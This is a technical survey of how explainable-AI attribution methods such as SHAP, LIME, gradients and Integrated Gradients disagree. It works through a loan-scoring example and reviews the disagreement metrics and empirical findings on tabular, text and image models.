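# Disagreement between explainable AI methods and the reliability of their explanations

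## What do explanation methods compute?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that tries to describe how a trained model arrives at its outputs. The models that predict best on large datasets are often deep neural networks or ensembles of many decision trees, and even specialists cannot tell by inspecting them why a given input led to a given output. The best-known XAI methods list the few features that mattered most to a prediction. Commonly used methods often produce different lists for the same model and input. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) calls this the disagreement problem and observes that practitioners who encounter it tend to choose between methods by personal preference.

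A bank, for example, might train a credit model on past loans. For each new applicant, the model takes in features such as income, length of credit history and existing debts, and returns a score. The bank lends if the score is high enough. When the bank turns someone down, the applicant may want to know why, and so may the engineer who built the model and the official who supervises the bank.

A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour produced after training, without changing the model. It is local if it concerns one prediction, here one applicant's score, rather than the model as a whole. Local explanations come in two main forms. A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to the prediction. A counterfactual explanation is a version of the input, changed as little as possible, for which the model gives a different outcome. An example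 is the same applicant with a higher income, whom the bank would have accepted.

Many attributions also depend on a baseline, the value used to represent a feature's absence. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so measuring the effect of leaving out someone's income requires choosing another income to put in its place. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the usual baselines: all zeros, the population average, a case from the training data or, for a picture, a blurred copy.

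To see what the methods compute, take a scoring model small enough to work through by hand. Let x₁ be an applicant's income and x₂ the length of her credit history, both in rescaled units, and let the score be

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂² + 0.5·x₁

The applicant is at (2, 1), so her score is 2 + 1 = 3. The baseline is (0, 0), where the score is 0. The term x₁·x₂² is an interaction, a part of the output that depends on several features jointly and cannot be split into one term per feature.

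### Methods that remove features

The most direct way to learn whether a feature matters is to take it away and run the model again. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded, at each position, the probability that an image classifier assigned to the correct class. In one photograph of a Pomeranian, that probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball", because the ball was still in view. The technique goes by the name of occlusion. For a table of features its formula is

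occlusionᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ at its baseline)

Occlusion measures how much the output drops when one feature alone is removed. The applicant's full score is 3. Without income it is f(0, 1) = 0, a drop of 3, and without a credit history it is f(2, 0) = 1, a drop of 2. The drops add up to 5, more than the full score, because removing either feature also removes their interaction, so occlusion counts the interaction for both.

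What a removal costs depends on which other features have already gone. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way of dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players, averages over all the possibilities. The features are the players. A coalition S is a set of features that keep the applicant's values while the rest sit at the baseline, and v(S) is the model's output for that mixture. With d features in all, the Shapley value of feature i is a sum over every coalition S that leaves i out:

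φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The second bracket is the feature's marginal contribution, the change in output when it joins S. The first is the probability that exactly the members of S come before feature i if all the features arrive in random order. So φᵢ is the average change in output when feature i arrives. The applicant has two features, which can arrive in two orders. If income comes first, it lifts the score from 0 to 1, and credit history then lifts it from 1 to 3. If credit history comes first, it adds nothing, and income then adds 3. Income averages (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and credit history (2 + 0)/2 = 1. The two Shapley values sum to 3 because Shapley values always sum to the difference between the output and the baseline output.

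Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the most widely known explanation framework on this idea and named it SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations. They considered all explanations that take the form of a constant plus one term for each feature present, and proved that only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the terms add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature's contribution grows or stays the same regardless of which other features are present. The theorem takes the values v(S) as given, so it does not determine what the model's output should be when features are missing. Lundberg and Lee define that output as the model's average prediction given the features that are present. Since this average is hard to compute, they approximate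 it by treating the features as independent and replacing the missing ones with values from the data, or more crudely with their means.

Exact Shapley values need the output for every one of the 2ᵈ coalitions, which is out of reach for most real models. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose estimator in the same paper, gets round this with a regression. It runs the model on a sample of coalitions and fits a linear function to the results, giving each coalition the weight

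(d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. Under these weights, with the fit forced to be exact for the empty and the full coalition, the coefficients of the regression are the Shapley values. For the applicant, the coefficients have to add up to 3 while staying as near as possible to the outputs 1 (income alone) and 0 (credit history alone). The best compromise is 2 and 1, as before.

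KernelSHAP borrowed the regression from LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, had introduced a year earlier. LIME first translates the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or the patches of a picture. It then makes a few thousand altered copies in which a random selection of the parts is missing, runs the model on every copy, and weights each copy by its closeness to the original. Finally it fits a linear model g to the weighted results, choosing the g that minimises

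Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here z is an altered copy of the input, z′ is the record of which parts it still contains, and π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) is its weight. The weight falls with the copy's distance D from the original, and the user sets how quickly it falls by choosing the width σ. The penalty Ω keeps the explanation short, in practice by capping the number of features with a non-zero coefficient. A LIME score is a coefficient of g, a linear approximation of the model near this one input. It measures how much a part's presence changes the output of g.

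LIME's scores for the two-feature applicant depend on the weights. If "missing" means "at the baseline", all four combinations of the two features enter the regression, and each missing feature halves a copy's weight, the coefficients are 7/3 for income and 4/3 for credit history. Flatter weights move them towards the Shapley values (2, 1), and steeper weights move them towards the occlusion scores (3, 2). The fitted line also puts the applicant's own score at about 2.78 instead of 3. Lundberg and Lee had this kind of discrepancy in mind when they objected that LIME's weights are a rule of thumb and that its scores need not add up to the prediction.

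### Methods that use gradients

Occlusion, KernelSHAP and LIME only have to run the model. For a neural network it is also possible to compute the derivative of the output with respect to every input in a single backward pass, which is much cheaper. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the linear case. If a score is a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight shows how important its pixel is. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives:

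gradientᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

This is the vanilla gradient, or saliency. Simonyan and colleagues used its absolute value, which picks out the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. In the loan example, the gradient at (2, 1) is (1.5, 4), so raising income by 0.01 would raise the score by about 0.015, and raising credit history by 0.01 would raise it by about 0.04. These rates of change describe how the score would respond if the applicant's figures moved a little, but they do not divide up her 3 points.

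Multiplying each derivative by the value of its feature turns the rate into an amount:

gradient × inputᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. For a linear model the estimate is exact. For the applicant it gives (3, 4), which adds up to 7, more than double her score, because the slope at (2, 1) is much steeper than on most of the way up from zero. The multiplication also gives a score of 0 to any feature whose value is 0. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a black ball on a white background. If the number for black is 0, the map will never highlight the ball, even when the classifier has recognised it correctly. Similarly, a borrower with zero missed payments would get no credit for them, however heavily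 the model rewarded a clean record.

Smilkov and colleagues were after a different defect. Maps of the raw gradient look speckled, and they suspected that the derivative of an image network jumps about between images that a person could not tell apart. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the input n times and averages the gradients:

SmoothGradᵢ = (1/n) · Σ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x + noise)

SmoothGrad's score for a feature is the output's average sensitivity to that feature over many slightly noisy copies of the input. *SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise* reports that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the input's range worked well and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 on both features, the applicant's scores approach (1.75, 4) as the number of copies grows, which is close to the plain gradient.

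A gradient can miss a feature altogether. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a function of one variable that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 its derivative is 0, so the gradient gives x no importance, although x is the only thing that the output depends on. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, takes the gradient at every point on the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, averages it, and multiplies by the distance that the feature has travelled:

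IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For the applicant, the line consists of the points (2α, α) for α from 0 to 1, and the gradient at each point is (α² + 0.5, 4α²). The average gradient along the line is (5/6, 4/3). Income increases by 2 units and credit history by 1, so their scores are 5/3 and 4/3. These sum to 3, the difference in output between the applicant and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it holds for almost any differentiable model. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, and they advise checking that the scores add up to the difference in output. They also advise choosing a baseline that carries no signal and gives a model output near zero, such as a black image.

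Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both divide the difference between the output and the baseline output among the features, but they can divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers. When the input goes from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 3), Integrated Gradients assigns the whole change in output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the line, while the Shapley calculation assigns half to each feature. Although Sundararajan and colleagues developed Integrated Gradients, they call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

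### The scores side by side

| Method | Income (x₁) | Credit history (x₂) | Sum | Higher score | What the number means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.5 | 4 | – | x₂ | change in output per unit of a very small change in the feature |
| Gradient × input | 3 | 4 | 7 | x₂ | that rate times the feature's value |
| Integrated Gradients | 5/3 | 4/3 | 3 | x₁ | share of the output, following a straight line from the baseline |
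| Shapley value | 2 | 1 | 3 | x₁ | share of the output, averaged over orders of arrival |
| Occlusion | 3 | 2 | 5 | x₁ | output lost when only this feature goes |

The gradient and gradient times input rank the applicant's credit history as most important, while Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and occlusion rank her income first. The methods disagree because each measures a different quantity, and these quantities differ when the model contains an interaction. Errors in arithmetic, random sampling and uncertainty about the model can be ruled out, since every value was calculated exactly from a known formula. Han and colleagues show that all of these methods amount to fitting a linear function to the model and differ only in where they fit it and how they measure the error.

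### Counterfactual explanations

A numerical share such as 5/3 may be of little use to an applicant who has been refused a loan. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes telling applicants how different inputs would have changed the decision. For example, the bank refused an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted her with an income of £45,000. A counterfactual explanation gives the actual values of some variables, other values for the same variables, and the outcome the model would have returned for those other values, all else being equal. Ideally, the change is as small as possible. The explanation does not require describing the model's inner workings. Wachter and colleagues consider this an advantage because a layperson could do little with millions of parameters and companies prefer to keep them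 secret.

Suppose the bank lends at a score of 4 and the applicant has a score of 3. To reach 4, she must raise either her income from 2 to about 2.67 or her credit history from 1 to about 1.22, with the other feature unchanged. In these units, credit history needs the smaller change, although Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and occlusion all rank it second. More generally, Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2020) state in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* that a high attribution score does not imply that changing the feature is necessary or sufficient for a different outcome, and that the features a counterfactual changes may not be the ones with the highest attribution scores.

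A counterfactual explanation depends on how "close" is defined, which requires deciding how a unit of income compares with a unit of credit history. Several different changes may also lead to acceptance. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering a varied set, because the applicant sometimes cannot make the smallest change. The choice of search algorithm then affects which changes the applicant sees.

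### Who uses explanations, and for what

Mothilal and colleagues mention that explanations can help developers debug a model, help auditors check its properties, and provide trust and recourse for the people affected. Recourse means the changes a person can make to obtain a better decision. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) examined how organisations used explanations and found that most deployments served machine-learning engineers debugging the model, while few reached the people it affected.

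Explanation methods have had some convincing successes in debugging. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data. The words with the highest scores included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which belong to message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class, so the accuracy was partly an accident of the dataset. Sundararajan and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients on a network that predicts the activity of molecules and noticed that atoms with different neighbours received identical scores. The cause was a flaw in the network's architecture. In both cases, a rough ranking was enough to raise a suspicion that an engineer could then check by other means.

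Explanations have to meet a stricter standard in lending. A creditor in the United States that refuses an application must send the applicant a notice with the "principal reasons", a requirement that dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the responsible regulator, clarified in 2022 that the requirement applies in full to decisions by complex algorithms, and the official commentary forbids leaving out any factor that was a principal reason. The law is also meant to discourage discrimination, and an inaccurate explanation would defeat that aim because a lender could report a harmless reason when the real one was a protected characteristic.

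Attribution methods are an obvious way to fill in these notices. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) recommends SHAP for justifying individual rejections, but cautions that reasons which shift whenever the lender recalibrates the model create a compliance risk. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives a detailed procedure. The lender uses an approved applicant as the baseline, replaces blocks of related fields with the refused applicant's values, and computes a Shapley value for each block. With six blocks, each comparison takes 64 runs of the model. The block that accounts for most of the shortfall is the leading candidate for the notice, though a block for revolving credit, for instance, does not show whether the problem was a high balance or a low limit.

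The explanation also depends on the choice of comparison applicant. In the two-feature model, income has the larger Shapley value against the baseline (0, 0). The refused applicant scores 10.5 points less than an approved applicant at (3, 2), whose score is 13.5. The same calculation attributes 3 of those points to income and 7.5 to credit history, so a lender giving only one reason would have to change it from income to credit history.

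The disagreement between the two notices does not show that one is false or that both are worthless. Comparing two methods' lists shows whether the methods agree, but not whether either explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes what the model does at a given input. Two methods can agree and both be wrong, and two accurate descriptions can differ because they describe different things, as the gradient and the Shapley value do here. An explanation's usefulness depends on who receives it. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can take in hundreds or thousands of contributing features, however exact their weights. An applicant who learns precisely how much her short credit history counted against her may still have no way to lengthen it before she needs the loan.

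## How is disagreement measured, and how much of it is there?

The interaction in the two-feature loan model is strong enough to make the methods disagree about which feature ranks first. Real models have more features, and how often their explanations disagree depends partly on what counts as a disagreement, because two lists of scores can differ in ways no reader would care about. Krishna, Han and colleagues therefore began *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) by asking people who use the methods at work what they count as a disagreement.

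### What data scientists call disagreement

In half-hour interviews, 25 data scientists at technology and financial companies in the United States described their daily use of explanation methods such as LIME, SHAP and gradients. Of the 25, 22 (88 per cent) almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 (84 per cent) had often run into disagreement between the methods. These percentages are weak evidence about data scientists in general, because the sample was small and everyone in it already relied on such tools.

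Twenty-one of them considered the set of top features the most important part of an explanation, and they usually looked at the first five to ten. Nineteen cared about signs, which show whether a feature pushed the model towards or away from its prediction. One had seen two explanations of a loan refusal, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal and one in which it counted against it, and would have trusted the model based only on the first. Eighteen paid attention to the order of the top features, and sixteen to the order of particular features, such as whether salary ranked above credit score.

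All but one of the participants (96 per cent) considered raw scores from different methods incomparable, because LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model while SHAP returns shares of the predicted probability. Similarly, in the loan example, the difference between credit history's gradient of 4 and its Shapley value of 1 is not meaningful.

### Six metrics

Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six metrics. Each compares two explanations of the same prediction, and a lower value always means more disagreement. Four of the metrics use only the top-k features, the k features with the largest scores in absolute value:

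- Feature agreement is the number of features that appear in both top-k lists, divided by k.
- Rank agreement is the number that appear in both lists at the same position, divided by k.
- Sign agreement is the number that appear in both lists with the same sign, divided by k.
- Signed rank agreement is the number that appear in both lists at the same position and with the same sign, divided by k.

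The other two cover any set of features that the user selects, which can be all of them:

- Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. For d features without ties it equals 1 − 6·Σδᵢ² / (d(d² − 1)), where δᵢ is the difference between the two positions of feature i.
- Pairwise rank agreement is the fraction of all pairs of features that both explanations put in the same order.

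Suppose that two methods explain the same refusal by a loan model with seven features. A positive score counts in the applicant's favour.

| Position | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | missed payments (−0.90) | missed payments (−0.31) |
| 2 | income (+0.60) | credit history (+0.22) |
| 3 | debts (−0.50) | debts (+0.18) |
| 4 | credit history (+0.30) | time in job (+0.12) |
| 5 | loan size (−0.20) | income (+0.09) |
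| 6 | time in job (+0.10) | loan size (−0.05) |
| 7 | age (+0.05) | age (+0.01) |

With k = 5, four features are in both lists: missed payments, income, debts and credit history. Feature agreement is therefore 4/5 = 0.8. Debts have opposite signs in the two explanations, so sign agreement is 3/5 = 0.6. Only missed payments and debts have the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is 2/5 = 0.4. Only missed payments have both the same position and the same sign, so signed rank agreement is 1/5 = 0.2. Over all seven features, the differences in position are 0, 3, 0, 2, 1, 2 and 0. Their squares add up to 18, so the rank correlation is 1 − 6·18/(7·48), or about 0.68. Of the 21 pairs of features, 16 are in the same order in both explanations, so pairwise rank agreement is about 0.76.

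One pair of explanations thus gets values from 0.2 to 0.8. Rank agreement is especially sensitive to small changes in order. If B were A's list with "time in job" moved up to first place, every other feature in the top five would move down one position. Rank agreement would then be 0, although four of the five features would still be the same and in the same relative order.

### What two random rankings would score

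When interpreting any of the metrics, it helps to know what value two unrelated rankings would produce. For example, two lists of five features drawn from the same seven must share at least three, so their feature agreement cannot be lower than 0.6. A value of 0.8 therefore shows less agreement than it would if the minimum were zero.

Suppose A and B each rank d features at random. Each feature in A's top k then has a k/d chance of being in B's top k, so the expected feature agreement is k/d. A and B have the same feature at any given position with probability 1/d, so the expected rank agreement is 1/d for every k. If each sign is also random, positive or negative with equal probability, the expected sign agreement is k/(2d) and the expected signed rank agreement is 1/(2d). Rank correlation averages 0, and pairwise rank agreement averages 1/2.

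| Metric (k = 5, d = 7) | Explanations A and B | Two random rankings, on average | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Sign agreement | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Rank agreement | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Rank correlation | 0.68 | 0 | −1 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0 |

The feature agreement of 0.80 is the highest number in the second column but only a little better than chance, while the rank agreement of 0.40 is nearly three times the chance level. For sign agreement, a coin toss is probably too low a baseline. If more missed payments always lower a model's score, most methods will give missed payments a negative sign even when they rank that feature differently.

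Krishna and colleagues also use seven features and k = 5 in their main experiment, and they count any value under 0.75 as non-trivial disagreement. With these settings, feature agreement for a single prediction can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and random rankings average 0.71. Two unrelated methods would therefore average only slightly below 0.75, so an average slightly above it is little evidence of agreement.

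### Results on tables of features

The main experiment used COMPAS, a dataset of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features such as age and number of prior offences. The models had to predict whether the COMPAS algorithm, a commercial tool that American judges use, had rated a defendant at high or low risk of reoffending. A second dataset, German Credit, contains 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features. On each dataset, Krishna and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network with three hidden layers.

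They explained the predictions with LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which makes 15 pairs of methods. Several of these methods rely on random samples or approximate sums, so using too few samples could itself cause disagreement. They therefore increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing noticeably, or went well beyond the recommended number. On images, for example, they used 400 steps for Integrated Gradients, for which the recommended maximum is 300, and 200 noisy copies for SmoothGrad instead of 50. For LIME and KernelSHAP, they used 100 altered copies per image, after tests showed that the scores barely changed beyond 50.

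For the neural network on COMPAS, feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were somewhat higher than the other metrics. Random rankings would show the same pattern, so it is not evidence that the methods agree on which features matter and differ only on their order. Rank correlation is easier to interpret because its chance level is zero. It varied widely, and in the paper's reviewed 2024 version, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on multiple data points, up from 10 in the 2022 preprint. With only seven features, though, the coefficient is noisy. Its standard deviation for two unrelated rankings is 1/√6, or about 0.41, so even methods that agree fairly well on average will sometimes produce a negative value. Sarpong and Commey summarise the study's results as median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that users widely treat as interchangeable, which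 gives a better idea of the usual level.

For every metric and every k, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but every comparison across these pairs showed strong disagreement. The first pair measures how fast the output changes with each feature, while the second measures how much each feature contributes to the output. In a survey that accompanied the experiments, everyone who saw a plain gradient explanation next to a SmoothGrad one thought the two agreed at least to some extent, and everyone who saw one next to an Integrated Gradients explanation thought the two disagreed.

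Rank agreement at k is the share of the first k positions that hold the same feature in both lists. Rank agreement and signed rank agreement fell as k increased, so the methods matched more often at the top of the list than further down. Chance cannot explain this, because two random rankings of d features have an expected rank agreement of 1/d for every k. A reader who looks only at the first feature will see less disagreement than one who reads all five in order.

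Krishna and colleagues found more disagreement on German Credit than on COMPAS. For example, rank agreement was lower on German Credit when they compared the top quarter, half and three quarters of each dataset's features. They suggest that this is because German Credit has 20 features, which allow many more orderings than COMPAS's seven. The rank agreement expected by chance is 0.14 for COMPAS and 0.05 for German Credit, so the metric would fall even if the methods matched each other equally well. The reviewed version of the paper tests the effect of feature count better by adding two larger tabular datasets, one on forest cover with 54 features and one on gas concentrations with 128. It measures disagreement for neural networks on all four datasets using rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, whose chance levels do not depend on the number of features. Disagreement did not change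 drastically between 7 and 128 features, except that LIME and KernelSHAP had substantially lower rank correlations with the other methods on the gas dataset.

The explanations of the neural network disagreed at least as much as those of the logistic regression on both datasets. Krishna and colleagues take this as a hint that disagreement increases with the complexity of the model, since a complicated function is harder to approximate with a simple one. The evidence for this is weak. The network was slightly less accurate than the regression on both datasets, at 0.73 against 0.75 on COMPAS and 0.64 against 0.65 on German Credit. Approving everyone in German Credit would be right about 70 per cent of the time, since 700 of the 1,000 applicants are good risks, so both models had learned little about credit.

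Measured disagreement also depends on how strict the metrics are. The reviewed version reports slightly less disagreement under some variants, including rank correlation computed on only the top five features, but the general pattern remained.

### Results on text

A text has a feature for every word, which leaves much more room for disagreement. Krishna and colleagues trained an LSTM, a neural network that reads a text word by word, to sort news items into world, sports, business and science or technology. It was right 91 per cent of the time. They then compared the 11 words each method ranked highest (k = 11), a quarter of the average text length. For most pairs of methods, rank agreement was below 0.1, meaning that the two methods put different words at more than nine of every ten positions. With about 44 words, two random rankings would score 0.02, so a value near 0.1 is poor agreement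 but still several times the chance level.

Agreement was higher on the less strict metrics. Rank correlations were between 0.4 and 0.6 for LIME and the other methods, and between 0.2 and 0.4 for KernelSHAP and the others. The plain gradient and gradient × input had a feature agreement of 0.61, against a chance level of 0.25, although they had disagreed strongly on tabular data. Two methods that agree on one kind of data may therefore disagree on another.

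An earlier study had already shown how much the results depend on the model. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) examined, and ultimately rejected, the practice of judging new explanation methods by their correlation with established ones. They compared LIME, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which traces the difference between an input and a reference input back through the network. They also included Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which approximate Shapley values by building on Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT respectively, and attention weights, which some language networks use to determine how much each word contributes to the next step of the computation.

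The networks were a BiLSTM, which reads the text in both directions, and DistilBERT, a small version of the transformer BERT. Neely and colleagues trained both on five tasks. Two involved judging the sentiment of film reviews, and three involved comparing pairs of texts, for example to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. They explained 500 random examples from each test set.

Their metric was Kendall's τ, which is the number of word pairs that two explanations rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. For explanations A and B above, τ is (16 − 5)/21 = 0.52. It equals twice the pairwise rank agreement, minus one, so two random rankings score zero on average.

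| Mean Kendall's τ | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| All methods except attention | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Attention against the other methods | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, short film reviews | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, long film reviews | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients, short film reviews | 0.50 | 0.29 |

The average in the first row excludes comparisons between a method and its own SHAP version, which would have raised it. Across both models the average is 0.27, meaning that two methods put about 63 per cent of word pairs in the same order. For DistilBERT alone the figure is 55 per cent, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

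The most striking comparison is in the third row, where Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT produced almost the same ranking for one network and unrelated rankings for the other, DistilBERT, on the same short reviews. DistilBERT was the more accurate model on all five tasks, so poor training does not explain the low agreement. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP also agreed only weakly, with an average τ of 0.28, although both approximate Shapley values.

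A low τ may exaggerate how much two methods disagree about the important words, because the metric gives every pair of words the same weight. In a film review, a few words like "dreadful" may determine the sentiment, and Neely and colleagues note that human annotators would probably be unsure how to rank the rest. Two methods could agree completely about the decisive words and still get a low τ because they rank "the", "of" and "film" differently.

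Comparing only the top k words avoids this problem but makes the result depend on k. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) measured this dependence in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*. Their DistilBERT model classified whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The texts averaged 21 tokens (words or pieces of words), of which human annotators had marked about four as important. For each token, Kamp and colleagues calculated the share of methods that had it in their top k, then averaged over all tokens that at least one method had chosen. If two methods share m tokens, this average is k/(2k − m), which is never below one half. The study's values therefore look more favourable than they would as feature agreement.

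For most pairs of methods, agreement increased with k. Agreement has to approach 1 as k approaches the length of the sentence, just as k/d does. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) warns that a low k may leave out important tokens, while a high one lets in unimportant tokens and artificially boosts agreement. The 2023 study proposes letting k vary, counting a token only if its score is above the average for the text and higher than those of its immediate neighbours. This selects about 4.5 tokens per text for a SHAP variant and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients. Agreement between gradient × input and the other methods was 0.10 higher than with a fixed k of 1, but only 0.01 higher than with a fixed k of 5. Part of the disagreement measured at very small k therefore comes from cutting the lists off too early.

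The same experiment contradicts the LSTM results on which methods agree most. LIME and the SHAP variant agreed most, especially at small k, and pairs that included Integrated Gradients or gradient × input agreed least. On the news items, the closest agreement had been among gradient methods. The two studies differ in model, task, metric and k, so it is unclear which of these explains the contradiction.

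In 2022, Roy and colleagues computed feature, rank and sign agreement between LIME and SHAP for models that predict software defects, according to *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), a study of the disagreement problem in text summarisation.

### Results on images

Agreement was both highest and lowest on images. Krishna and colleagues used ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on photographs that come with a map of the objects in them. They treated each region of the map, or superpixel, as one feature for LIME and KernelSHAP, and each pixel as one feature for the gradient methods. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, a feature agreement of 0.95 and even a signed rank agreement of 0.82. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001, which is what two random rankings would give, and other pairs of gradient methods also disagreed strongly.

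Krishna and colleagues conclude that disagreement may depend on how finely the image is divided. Their experiment cannot isolate that effect, because it used different methods for pixels and superpixels. LIME and KernelSHAP are similar methods that differ mainly in their weights, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had already disagreed on tables with seven features. A fair test would apply the same two methods to both pixels and superpixels. For the same reason, Sarpong and Commey's proposed protocol for investigating a disagreement begins by checking that both methods explain the same output number and use features of the same size.

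One classifier is also a narrow basis for conclusions about image models in general. ResNet-18 is a convolutional network, which scans the picture with small filters, and transformers have since overtaken this type in computer vision. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) tested 13 attribution methods on eight image models of both types. It ranked the methods by performance, not agreement, and the ranking on convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers.

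### Newer language models

Tests on later language models also find disagreement, though they measure it differently. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, applied six attribution methods to BERT and its 2024 successor ModernBERT. They trained both models on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of full stops and commas, with random labels. There was nothing to learn, so no token or position should have stood out. For each method, they recorded the highest-scoring token and its position in each of 1,000 test sequences. They compared the resulting distributions of tokens and positions between methods using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

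In five of six combinations of model and dataset, the plain gradient's preferred positions were the furthest from those of the other methods. On strings of full stops and commas, its average distance from the other methods was 0.38 for BERT and 0.51 for ModernBERT.

The methods were no closer together overall on the newer model, ModernBERT. Averaged over all six methods, the distance between preferred positions was smaller for ModernBERT on two of the three datasets and larger on the third. The distance between preferred tokens was larger on all three, for instance 0.35 compared with 0.22 on sequences of assorted punctuation marks. These numbers probably understate the disagreement about individual texts. Two methods that each choose the first token half the time and the last token half the time have a distance of 0, even if they never choose the same token in the same text.

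The researchers repeated the test on a task that both models had mastered, recognising statements of cause and effect. Each text had three sentences, and the researchers recorded which one contained the top token. For texts without causal statements, the distances between methods on ModernBERT were only 0.02 to 0.03. Distributions over three sentences have less room to differ than distributions over 20 positions.

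A large language model can also explain its own answers on request. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) tests such explanations on the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. The models scored the features and gave a counterfactual explanation, and the study measured whether the counterfactual changed the highest-scoring features. Agreement was low for ChatGPT-5 and especially for Llama-3.1, and higher for Claude-4.6. In most configurations, it was lower when the features were individual tokens. Some of that drop would occur even if the explanations were equally coherent, because chance overlap shrinks when there are more features to choose from. The study compares two kinds of explanation from the same model, so its results are not directly comparable with feature agreement between LIME and SHAP.

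### Disagreement within a single method

Disagreement between methods can be compared with the disagreement between random rankings, or with how much a single method's explanations differ when something else changes. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used SHAP throughout and varied the model. Among pairs of models that made the same prediction, 35.4 per cent had explanations with a rank correlation below 0.5, and the average correlation was 0.57. The share of pairs below 0.5 was above 60 per cent on a text dataset with 856 features and below 20 per cent on a banknote dataset with four. The correlation between two random rankings of four features would be below 0.5 in 79 per cent of cases, so the banknote models' explanations agreed far more than they would by chance. The average of 0.57 is within the range that Krishna and colleagues found between LIME and other methods on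 news items. The datasets are too different for an exact comparison, but replacing the model can evidently change an explanation about as much as replacing the method.

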